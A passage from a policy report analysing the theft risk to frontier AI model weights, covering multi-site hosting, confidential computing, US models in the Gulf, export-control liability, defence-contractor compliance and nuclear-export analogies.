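For a given risk at each site, the formula overstates the total risk from a large number of sites if they share flaws, because it assumes that breaches are independent. Take the earlier example, with h at 0.10 and a at 0.05, and suppose that each year there is a 4 per cent chance that a thief finds a flaw that opens every site at once. That chance accounts for most of the risk at each foreign site, but a thief with such a flaw could have taken the weights at home anyway. The total risk with six foreign sites is then about 0.15 instead of 0.34.

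The export control also reduces risk less when sites share flaws. Closing four of the six sites lowers the total risk of theft from about 0.15 to 0.12, compared with a drop from 0.34 to 0.19 if breaches were independent. If shared flaws caused all the risk abroad, closing foreign sites would not lower the total at all. Repairing the common software would reduce the risk at every site, including those at home, where the export control doesn't apply.

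The argument for fewer sites is weak if the thief is a hacker with a stock of undisclosed software flaws, which is how people usually imagine a top intelligence service. It is stronger if the threat is a bribed technician, a dishonest supplier or a government order, because each of these usually gives access to one site. These are also the risks that a new site in a new country adds.

A breach at one site can also lead to a breach at another because the two are connected. An intruder in a foreign data centre may find passwords or links that lead back to the developer's own network. The intruder could then steal the newest model from the home site, even if the foreign site held only an older one. The formula leaves out this risk because it assumes that opening a foreign site has no effect on h.

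### What encryption protects on someone else's machine

Ordinary encryption stops protecting the weights once a machine decrypts them to run the model. Confidential computing can protect them at that stage too. The processor sets aside an isolated area of memory for a program and encrypts it with keys that the rest of the machine never has, so even an administrator with full control of the operating system can't read its contents.

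*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends this protection to its AI chips. The protection covers the weights in the ordinary processor, on the links between chips and in the AI chips' memory. Before sending the key that unlocks the weights, the developer can ask the machine for attestation, a signed report that the hardware is genuine and running the approved software. A company in California can therefore refuse to unlock its model on a machine in Abu Dhabi that fails the check.

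RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that this was the right next step for protecting weights. RAND included it in SL4 but judged the technology not yet ready for ordinary commercial use. The technology has matured since then, but researchers have also learned more about its limits.

Two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, defeated the protection on current server processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that both require attaching a device to the machine's main memory, and both exploit a shortcut in how processors encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can learn something about the data from repeated results. A software update can't fix this because the encryption is built into the chip.

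These attacks target the ordinary processor and its memory, while a running model's weights sit mostly in the AI chips. But *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, says that the sealed program on the ordinary processor has full power to configure the AI chip. An attacker who compromises that program also compromises much of the protection around the AI chip. The study adds that joining the two kinds of chip creates more places to attack, including the links between them.

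Attestation can fail too. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail can recover a key that Intel's machines use to prove they are genuine. A remote developer then has no reliable way to tell a protected machine from a fake one. The paper also shows that software alone could extract a root secret from one generation of AMD's server processors.

*TEE Anchor* points out that machines in a tightly guarded data centre resist the physical attacks better, because an outsider can't easily get a device inside. The guards are much less reassuring when the suspected thief is the company that employs them or a government that can give them orders. Confidential computing therefore lowers the risk from hackers and curious administrators considerably, but lowers the risk from whoever has custody of the hardware by less, so a developer still has to choose its host carefully.

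### American models in the Gulf

In May 2025, for example, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed with the United States to build a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) says the Emirati company G42 will build it and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, or up to half the world's population.

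Usable weights of recent American models are almost certainly in the UAE already. According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, eligible business and education customers can have the GPT-5.6 family, which is recent but no longer OpenAI's newest, run for them only on chips in the UAE. A chip can't run a model without its weights, so OpenAI must have put a working copy there. Only GPT-5.2 was available when the service launched, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. OpenAI later added GPT-5.5 and one GPT-5.6 model, then the rest of the GPT-5.6 family.

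OpenAI's description of the service doesn't identify the building, the company that runs the machines or the protections around the weights. The copies may be at Stargate UAE or somewhere else. OpenAI doesn't offer this service in Saudi Arabia, so the case there concerns chips that could one day run such models.

### What Washington requires

American officials have described the security terms for the Gulf only in outline. When the two governments announced the campus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that any such data centre would have to work with operators approved by the US government, and gave examples including Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI (The National, *Trump AI diplomacy*, 2025). In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi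 Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them.

Even supporters of the deals found this too vague. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) welcomed the approvals but asked the government to publish the requirements, including those on physical security and technology leaks to restricted countries, so that companies would know what to build.

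In July 2026 BIS gave the UAE much easier terms. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allowed Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. Everyone else in the country still needed one. Companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The AI Diffusion Rule had required unanimous agreement from a committee of several departments.

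The July rule does not mention model weights. Because BIS has also deleted 4E091, no entry on the US control list specifically covers the weights of GPT-5.6 when OpenAI sends them to Abu Dhabi. The unpublished conditions attached to the chips may specify how the companies must protect weights, but outsiders can't check.

Saudi Arabia has less secure access than the UAE. In EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), the political economist June Park says that the Saudi company Humain depends on a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, whereas the UAE has a standing status written into the regulations. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and Park says it is unclear whether Humain has a comparable arrangement.

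### Whether the Gulf sites are safe

Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, calls his company's security system the "gold standard". In The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), he says that the US government and Microsoft heavily influenced its design, and that it covers both the physical diversion of chips and access to the systems that use them. He also promises that the company will not relax under the easier terms. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the US government could cut off the chips on which his company's whole business depends if it caught the company helping to steal a model.

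David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defended the deals in 2025 by pointing to the size of the hardware. He said that AI chips are not like diamonds that someone could smuggle in a briefcase, and that a security agreement with inspections would deal with the risk that they end up in China. This is a fair argument about the hardware, but a model's weights can be copied onto a drive that fits in a briefcase. Inspectors can find missing chips by counting them, but they can't detect stolen weights this way because copying leaves the original in place.

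The critics worry most that G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, who is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. He might therefore want the government to compel access to a data centre that his own company is supposed to protect. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Tahnoon and others agreed in January 2025 to invest $500 million in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Democrats call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. If there is a conflict, Washington might also be slow to punish a breach of the security terms.

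Critics also point to Saudi Arabia's and the UAE's ties to China. The UAE promised in its agreement with Washington to cut its AI ties with China, and G42 has given up its Huawei holdings. But Park notes that the Emirati state funds Adia and Mubadala still invest in China, and that Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023. These links show that Chinese companies have contacts in both countries, but they are poor evidence that anyone has used those contacts to reach American weights. The critics' case generally rests on opportunity and motive, without a known theft.

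The July rule makes one attempt to deal with the ownership problem. G42 and Core42 lose their licence-free status on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or get new approval. According to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export-control experts had never seen such a condition and did not know what would satisfy it. It could mean anything from registering in an American state to selling a majority of the shares.

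American ownership would reduce some of the risk, because American managers could choose the staff and American courts could punish them for handing over the weights. But the buildings would still be in Abu Dhabi, where Emirati police can enter with an Emirati order. The same applies to Stargate UAE, even with OpenAI and Oracle running the machines.

A treaty could reduce that risk. Estonia keeps copies of its main government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, and EnterpriseAM reports that Luxembourg's officials may not enter it without Estonia's permission. If a host country made a similar promise about American weights, a secret order would at least breach an international agreement. Jesse Marks, a consultant quoted in the article, thinks accepting machines it can't look inside is a lot to ask of a host country. The Gulf states have been discussing such arrangements for their own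 data abroad, but none has one yet.

### What it costs to keep copies in few places

If the United States kept frontier weights out of the Gulf, customers there could still use the models over the internet, and the distance would matter little to most of them. Abu Dhabi is more than 11,000 kilometres from Virginia, and a signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the round trip takes a little over a tenth of a second at best. Users won't notice that delay when they are waiting several seconds for a written answer, though they might when talking to a voice assistant.

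Data laws are a bigger obstacle to using fewer sites than distance is. tbreak reports that rules requiring data to stay in the country are spreading through government, health care and finance in the UAE. A hospital that may not send patient records abroad can't use a model in Virginia, however fast the connection is. It needs a model that someone will run locally, and Chinese developers publish good ones. A developer can serve such customers by hosting an older model abroad and keeping its newest at home, as OpenAI did when it started its Emirati service with GPT-5.2. Hospitals may be content with the older model, and thieves abroad would have something less valuable to steal.

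American developers also want the Gulf's electricity and land. The Middle East Institute argues that the country with the most computing power will lead in AI, so the United States needs to build with partners overseas. This argument supports putting chips in the Gulf more strongly than it supports putting closed weights there, since a data centre can also run open models or do other computing. But a developer that has helped to pay for a gigawatt of chips will want to use them for its best products.

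Concentrating storage in fewer sites has also proved dangerous in wartime. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones. Iran's armed forces have also named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video.

Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the government now expects to spread the 5-gigawatt project over several sites, and is considering air defences and underground halls. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the project's details to meet security and resilience standards. The attacks are a strong argument against serving customers from one place, but a weaker one for keeping many usable copies of the weights. A developer can avoid losing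 the model by keeping an encrypted backup in another country, and needs usable copies in several places only to keep the service running after a strike.

Splitting a campus into several sites increases the risk of theft. If one campus with a yearly risk of 5 per cent became four sites with the same risk each, the chance of a breach at one or more of them would rise to about 19 per cent, assuming that breaches were independent. Smaller sites may also be harder to guard well. Consultants cited by EnterpriseAM estimate that fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million a site, which is negligible for a $30 billion campus but a significant expense for a small data centre. The developer can avoid most of the extra risk by loading closed weights at only two of the four sites, so that one can take over if the other is hit, and using the remaining sites for work that doesn't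 need those weights.

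## Whether legal security requirements protect secrets in practice

Rules on how companies guard weights lower the risk of theft only if companies follow them. No data centre had to meet the AI Diffusion Rule's security conditions, so the evidence has to come from fields with older export rules. American defence contractors hold designs that foreign spies want, and export law has covered those designs for decades. Countries that sell nuclear material and equipment have made physical protection a condition of sale since the 1970s.

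### Export-controlled designs that thieves took anyway

Between 2008 and 2014 Su Bin, a Chinese aviation specialist, worked with two members of China's military to break into the networks of American and European defence contractors. They took gigabytes of data on 32 US projects, according to The Register's *Chinese hacker jailed for shipping aerospace secrets home* (2016). Su admitted helping to steal information on the F-22 and F-35 fighters and Boeing's C-17 transport plane. He wrote in an email that the data would help China "stand easily on the giant's shoulders". The stolen data included export-controlled information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack*.

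The F-22 is a nearly clean test of how well a ban on lawful transfer protects secrets by itself. Congress has barred sales of the plane to every foreign government since the late 1990s, so China's chance of getting the designs lawfully (L in the earlier sum) was practically zero. The thieves stole them through the contractors' networks.

Early in 2018, hackers broke into the network of a company working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Rhode Island. The Washington Post reported in June that the hackers worked for the Chinese government and had taken 614 gigabytes of data, including plans for a supersonic missile that submarines could fire at ships. The contractor had kept all this on an unclassified network. American arms export rules normally regulate who a contractor may share technical data about weapons with.

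The naval theft also weakens the case that weights are safe because the file is so large. The compression described earlier would shrink a 4-terabyte frontier model to about 1 terabyte. The hackers stole more than half that much data, and a transfer that large is easy to spot only if somebody is watching the connection.

The same failure to guard a file would probably harm an AI developer more than an aircraft maker. A country that has the F-22's drawings still needs factories, materials and engine specialists to build the aircraft, so the United States could lose the drawings and keep much of its lead. Someone who has a model's weights needs only about thirty suitable chips to run it.

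Prosecutors used export law against Su. The Washington Times (2016) reports that he pleaded guilty to a single conspiracy count covering both the hacking and the illegal export of military data, with a maximum sentence of five years under the plea agreement. He received 46 months in prison and a $10,000 fine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced* says that Chinese military officers took part in the conspiracy. An American court can't easily reach those officers.

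### What the Pentagon required of its contractors

While Su's group was still active, the Pentagon began adding security requirements to its contracts. The main clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, gave contractors until the end of 2017 to adopt NIST SP 800-171, a government standard with 110 requirements, and also requires them to report breaches within 72 hours. The naval theft began within weeks of that deadline, and public accounts don't establish whether the contractor had met it.

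The clause protects controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The official register of such information has a category for export-controlled material. Export status is therefore useful even when it fails to stop a thief, because it gives a contractor a list to check its files against, and a contractor has to know which files are sensitive before it can protect them.

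Contractors often did not do what they had promised. In July 2019 the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, released an audit that the Secretary of Defense had requested. NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a note from a defence industry association, says that 248 cyber incidents at contractors between March 2015 and June 2018 prompted the audit. That is about six a month, and it includes only the incidents that contractors noticed and reported.

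The auditors selected 26 of 12,075 contractors and examined the security of nine. Crowell & Moring's *Uncontrolled Information* (2019) lists the common failings, all basic: weak passwords, no multifactor authentication, unpatched software flaws and poor control of removable drives. Inside Defense reports that the military services and defence agencies had no process for checking whether contractors used the required protections.

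Another audit, in 2022, looked at ten universities and companies doing military research. Four did not enforce strong passwords or a second login step, according to MeriTalk, and three were slow to find and fix flaws. These samples are too small to give a national rate. Even if the ten had been a random sample, four failures would be consistent with a true rate of about 12 to 74 per cent. But the problem recurred, and between 2018 and 2023 the DoD Office of Inspector General issued five audit reports on contractors' inconsistent compliance.

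By the time of the 2022 audit, an interim rule required new contractors to have an assessment on file. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the rule did not apply to existing contracts, including every contract the auditors had reviewed. A control on weights could leave the same gap if it covered only new exports and not copies that developers had already placed abroad.

Contractors did most of these assessments themselves, and a company's own score can be far from accurate. In 2025 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a federal claim. The Justice Department said that the company had reported a score of 104, on a scale from minus 203 to 110, and that an outside consultant later put the real score at minus 142. The company took almost a year to correct the score it had reported.

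### The attempt to send inspectors

To rely less on contractors' self-assessments, the Pentagon set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 and revised it in 2024. Under the plan, many contractors would need a certificate from an independent assessor before they could win work involving controlled information. ExecutiveGov estimates that about 80,000 of the department's 200,000 suppliers need the middle level of certification. Certificates at that level last three years, so if outside assessors inspected all 80,000 companies, they would have to complete more than 500 assessments a week.

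Auditors doubted that the scheme could do this. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (March 2026), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, found that the Pentagon had not worked out how to deal with outside problems such as a shortage of assessors. Shaw, a lawyer at Wiley Rein, describes a 2025 audit that found critical weaknesses in how the Pentagon authorised assessors. The DoD Office of Inspector General recommended, among other things, checking that every authorised assessor had signed its agreement and code of professional conduct.

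On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the phase of the CMMC scheme that would have required outside assessments from November. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* says the main reason was the burden on small businesses. Most contractors still don't have to let an independent inspector confirm that they meet the standard, nearly nine years after the deadline for meeting it.

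MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey of defence contractors in which 78 per cent were still working towards certification or already had it, while 22 per cent had slowed down or put it off. The survey comes from Redspin, which employs certified assessors and has an interest in the result. Only 23 per cent of the large contractors surveyed were relaxing what they demanded of their suppliers. An AI developer can likewise demand good security from the companies that host its model, whether or not the law requires it to.

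Sceptics can point out that export status did not keep foreign hackers out, and that written requirements often went unmet when nobody checked compliance. In the earlier formula, the chance of getting caught (d) was low, so ignoring the rules carried little risk. Even full compliance might not have been enough. NIST wrote a supplement, SP 800-172, for information that advanced state hackers are likely to target, and only the top level of CMMC draws on it.

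A rival needs only one careless holder, so partial compliance protects weights less than it might seem to. Suppose five organisations hold comparable weights, and each meets its security duties with a probability of 60 per cent. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five comply is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. If the probability for each is 90 per cent, the chance rises to only 59 per cent.

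But five companies are much easier to inspect than 80,000. Few companies in the world hold the weights of a frontier model, and all of them can afford a proper security team, unlike a small machine shop that makes aircraft parts. The Pentagon's scheme ran into trouble because it covered so many contractors and was expensive for the smallest. A government inspecting every building where frontier weights are kept would have neither problem, though it would need inspectors who understand AI systems and state hackers.

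### Who breaks export law when a hacker takes the file

A developer that guards its weights badly does not violate American dual-use export law when someone steals them. If it did, fear of the penalty would push every holder to protect its copies, even without special conditions, and the case for using export controls to improve security would be much simpler.

Lawyers once had some reason to worry that a company could be held responsible for exporting data that hackers stole from it. Export Law Blog, writing about stolen weapon designs, pointed out that the separate arms export rules defined "export" without an exception for hacked data. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed the issue for the rules that covered weights in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). BIS wrote that when someone breaks into a database, the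 hacker is responsible for the theft because he caused the release, and the "unwitting victim" is not. It compared the victim to a company that lawfully ships a machine abroad and doesn't cause somebody else's later illegal resale.

A holder loses this protection and is liable if it conspired with the thief, put the technology into the database knowing that the thief would later release it illegally, or gave someone a password knowing that this would lead to an unlicensed release. The table applies these rules to weights stored in Virginia, assuming that exporting them to any country requires a licence.

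| What happens | Who breaks export law |
|---|---|
| A hacker abroad breaks in and copies the file | The hacker |
| The developer gives a British engineer the means to read the file, and she reads it without a licence | The developer |
| An employee secretly gives a password to a foreign agent who he knows will copy the file | The employee and the agent |
| The developer sends a poorly encrypted backup to Germany without a licence | The developer, even if nobody ever reads it |
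| An American employee takes a copy home to Maryland | Nobody, until the copy goes abroad or to a foreigner |

It is hard to say when a developer has the knowledge needed for liability. The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a developer that found an intruder in its network and left the weights within reach might meet the definition. Knowing in general that a foreign state could probably get in is different. In its 2025 safety policy, Anthropic said publicly that its protections did not cover state programmes aimed specifically at the company. If that general knowledge were enough for liability, Anthropic would have been admitting to an export offence, which is hard to reconcile with what BIS wrote about victims.

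ExportComplianceManager (2023) takes the same view, telling government contractors that a theft of controlled data by foreign hackers is not an illegal export by the company. It advises them to encrypt such data, keep it separate, and store less of it on the network. Contractors follow that advice to limit the damage from a break-in and to meet their contracts, since export law doesn't punish them for the theft.

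Companies can be penalized for access that they themselves grant. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fined Intevac, a California company, $115,000 for giving a Russian employee a login to a server that held controlled designs for hard disks. Export Law Blog objected that BIS had ignored its own definition of a release, because being able to open a file is not the same as seeing its contents. BIS later took a view closer to this in the questions and answers it issued with the 2016 rule, saying that merely providing access does not trigger a licence requirement unless the technology is actually released.

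If an export licence sets security conditions, a developer that fails to meet them breaches the licence even if nobody steals the weights. For example, a licence might let a developer put weights in Frankfurt only on dedicated machines, and using shared ones would then be a breach. The ordinary licence requirement doesn't do this, so supporters of controls can't rely on it to make holders careful. The government has to specify the precautions and check that holders take them.

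### What export law requires at home

An American developer could keep weights under strict export controls on an unlocked server in Ohio, with only American staff in the room, and still comply with export law. The 2016 rule confirms that moving technology between states is not an export, and neither is sending it from one American to another inside the United States, whatever route it takes. The encryption standard described earlier applies to holders that send or store data abroad and want to avoid needing a licence, so it doesn't apply to the Ohio server.

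Even for data abroad, the standard leaves companies to judge what will protect the data in their circumstances. It refers to FIPS 140-2, a federal specification that defines four security levels for encryption products, but doesn't require a particular level. A company that judges wrongly has made an unlicensed export.

Export law affects security inside the country mainly through the rule on deemed exports, which the Bureau of Industry and Security also applies to a company's internal network. A laboratory with many foreign engineers therefore has to know who can open which files, which requires separate storage, individual logins and records. These measures also make theft harder, but the benefit depends on whom the company happens to employ.

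This pressure is now much weaker. BIS classes technology that is on no control list as EAR99, a residual category that needs a licence only for certain destinations, users and purposes. Closed weights have probably belonged in EAR99 since 4E091 was removed in November 2026, if they count as technology at all. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, suggest that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet on the main list. This would quickly restore a licence requirement, but the requirement would still not cover the server in Ohio.

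### Security as a condition of nuclear trade

Nuclear exporters have for decades attached security conditions to their exports, as supporters of controls want to do for weights. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments coordinate their export rules, asks suppliers to agree with the buyer's government on levels of physical protection, with stricter levels for more dangerous material. For 2 kilograms or more of plutonium, the guidelines call for a highly protected area, staff vetted for trustworthiness, and guards in close contact with an armed response force. The guidelines are not a treaty, but American law also makes adequate physical security a condition of nuclear export licences.

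Compliance has been patchy even for nuclear material. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 on 55 visits by American teams to foreign sites holding US nuclear material between 1994 and 2010. The sites met international security guidelines on about half of the visits. This shows that a government's signature on an agreement is poor evidence that its sites are secure. It doesn't show that the requirement was useless, because the teams did not choose sites at random and a visit that finds a weakness can lead to a fix.

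The comparison holds best for the supplier's leverage over buyers. Few countries could supply the material, buyers wanted it badly, and a supplier could refuse to send more fuel to a buyer that neglected security. American chips give Washington similar leverage over foreign data centres, because operators keep needing new chips. Weights give it less, because a buyer that already has a good model can run it for years without needing another, though it will fall behind.

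Inspectors can notice missing plutonium or missing chips, but not a copied file, so the nuclear comparison fails on this point. American nuclear agreements also usually give the United States the right to demand its material back if the other side breaks certain promises. A government could promise to return a model's weights, but nobody could confirm that it had kept no copy.

Centrifuge designs are the nuclear secret most like a weight file. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied them while working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took them home, where they became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme and later of sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Guards around the uranium could not have stopped him, because his job let him read the documents. A physical security rule protects weights from someone like Khan only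 if it also limits what staff can copy.

An American company that holds dangerous nuclear material also needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets security rules and inspects the site. The export condition requires foreign buyers to provide protection similar to what American holders must already provide. With the AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, the United States tried to impose detailed security requirements on foreign sites holding model weights when no federal law required a developer to protect the same weights in California.

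### Other laws and contracts that could set a baseline

A government that wants weights to be better protected has options besides export law. The instruments in the table below all concern how companies guard weights, but they apply to different holders and their requirements differ widely.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What level it demands | Who checks | Does it reach copies stored in the United States? |
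|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export conditions of the 2025 type | Companies that send weights abroad or host them there | The strictest federal cloud standard, plus limits on copying weights | Outside assessors and BIS | Hardly |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Whatever level the developer chooses and publishes | The state's attorney general | Yes |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market | "Adequate" protection, and for signatories a stated goal | The EU's AI Office | Yes |
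| US defence contracts | Contractors | NIST SP 800-171 for the government's information | Mostly the contractor itself | Yes, but often not the developer's own weights |
| Conditions on chip licences | Foreign buyers of restricted chips | Mostly unpublished | BIS | No |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies fully to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft by outsiders and staff. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

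The law covers weights stored in the country, which export law mostly does not, but it sets no minimum level of security. A developer could comply by announcing that it would defend only against amateur hackers and then doing so. Developers must report the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer that lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service might not have to tell the state. If the law improves security, it will mainly be because developers don't want customers and reporters to see them promise weak security.

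The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (the most capable ones) to ensure adequate security for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the servers are. The EU therefore claims authority over how an American developer guards its weights in Virginia, which American export law does not regulate.

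A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet the duty. Signatories state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders, and outsiders who don't work for a state. A March 2025 draft named RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final text omits it. Signatories also agree to tell the AI Office within five days if they learn that someone has taken a model's weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, though the Act's security duty still applies to it.

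Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far more than California can. But compliance is harder to check. The office can demand documents and access to a model, but European officials would struggle to inspect an American data centre without help from its owner or the US government. The word "adequate" is also loose enough for a developer to argue that it doesn't cover protection against foreign intelligence services, since no company could provide it.

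The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) was meant as the starting point for an international standard, and ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is the European version. Neither is binding by itself, but both are useful because a licence, contract or law could refer to them, so each government wouldn't have to write its own list. But a general baseline for all AI products is unlikely to include the measures RAND thinks are necessary to defend against a leading state.

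Government contracts can govern how model weights are stored domestically without any new law. The Pentagon's current clause protects information that belongs to the government or that a contractor produces for it, so it usually wouldn't cover a commercial model's weights. Congress has begun to fill this gap with the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, covering both theft and tampering, and to build on existing schemes such as CMMC. Given what happened to CMMC in July, it may be a long time before contractors put the new requirements into practice.

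A contract also binds only a company that the government wants to buy from. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the Trump administration put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government thereby gave up its leverage as a customer over a company whose weights it had good reason to want protected.

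Chip export licences give the US government strong leverage over data centres in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, but none over a developer in San Francisco, which doesn't need an export licence to buy chips in the US.

The June 2026 letters show that officials can get around some of these limits by bargaining. The first letter threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Company staff then met officials almost daily. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce reviewed the security concerns before lifting the restrictions, and that Anthropic had by then tightened Fable's safeguards.

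Export law thus changed how an American company ran a model at home, though no rule specified which safeguards to use. Officials could have asked for better protection of the weights in the same talks. But a company can't budget for a demand that comes without warning, and the other developers got no letter, so they had no new security duties.

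## How much time controls buy, and whether they provoke theft

A rival gains much less from a model's weights if it gets them a year late, because by then anyone may be able to download an equally good model. So people who agree that valuable weights will eventually leak can still disagree about export controls. Supporters think the delay is worth having. Sceptics reply that the delay is short, and that a rival who can no longer get the weights lawfully may try harder to steal them.

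### Why the cost of catching up falls

Tobias Sytsma's RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) treats delay as an economic problem. In his model, each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once one developer has shown that the capability is possible, the cost falls for everyone else as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then want the capability than the government is willing to allow, and the task of stopping the rest grows as the cost falls.

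Sytsma expects export controls to buy limited time but not to contain a capability permanently. He finds that a system of controls fails only if three conditions hold at once, two of which policy can influence, and that controls can weaken even if nobody changes the rules.

A much simplified version of the idea gives a sense of how much time. Suppose that the cost of a capability halves every *h* months, and that a rival acquires it as soon as the cost falls below what it is worth to the rival. A control that multiplies the cost by *m* then makes the rival wait longer by

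h × log₂ m.

If the cost halves every year, a control that doubles it causes a delay of one year, quadrupling it causes a delay of two, and multiplying it by eight causes a delay of three. Aschenbrenner guessed that the chip controls tripled Chinese computing costs, which would mean a delay of about 19 months if computing were the only cost. The equal gain he attributed to leaked research methods would cancel that delay.

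As Sytsma points out, raising the cost changes the decisions only of actors for whom the capability is barely worth buying. A control that triples the price doesn't delay a large state that would pay ten times the original price. This is a bigger problem for a control aimed mainly at China than for one aimed at smaller states and companies.

A rival also has several ways to get a model's abilities, and will presumably choose the cheapest. A control on lawful transfer therefore delays the rival only if lawful transfer was the cheapest way, and only until the next cheapest becomes worth paying for. As an invented example, suppose that getting the weights lawfully would cost a rival $50 million, stealing them $80 million and training an equal model $500 million. A ban on lawful transfer raises the rival's lowest cost from $50 million to $80 million, which delays it by about eight months if all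 these costs halve every year. If the ban comes with security conditions that raise the cost of theft to $400 million, the delay is three years. A control without security conditions may therefore cause little delay.

Sytsma says governments can extend the time that controls provide by choosing enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors to watch increases. For weights, that favours guarding the holders over tracking every possible thief, because cheaper hacking will increase the number of thieves but not, by itself, the number of buildings that hold frontier weights.

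The number of holders stays small only at the frontier. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* explains that more actors can build a model of a given ability as training gets more efficient, while the biggest investors use the same improvements to build better models. A control on weights would have to keep moving up to the newest models. 4E091 would have done this by exempting any closed model weaker than the best open one.

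Sytsma would use the time that controls buy to build defences and to control the other things someone needs to cause harm with an AI capability, which may stay scarce after the models have spread. For hacking, the obvious defence is to repair software before a Mythos-class model becomes widely available. That strengthens Moussouris's complaint about the June letters, because they took the best tool away from the people who would have used the time to make those repairs.

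### How fast a stolen model loses its value

The lag between Chinese and American models gives a rough idea of how long a stolen American model would stay useful. Most of China's leading developers let anyone download their best models, so the lag also shows roughly how long a closed model stays ahead of open ones. Just Security puts the average lag since 2023 at about seven months. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, reports that across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier.

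Suppose a stolen model's edge equals its lead in months over the best free model, and that this lead shrinks by one month every month. Adding up the edge over the time the thief has the model gives a rough score for the theft. If the lead at release is g months and the thief gets the weights d months later, the score is (g − d)²/2.

| Lead at release | Score if stolen on release day | Score if stolen two months later | Lost through the delay |
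|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| 13.5 months | 91 | 66 | 25 |

With a lead of 6.5 months, a two-month delay removes about half of the theft's value to the thief, but that value is small to begin with. If the lead were about twice as long, the same delay would remove more than twice as much value. A short lead therefore weakens the case for both stealing weights and withholding them.

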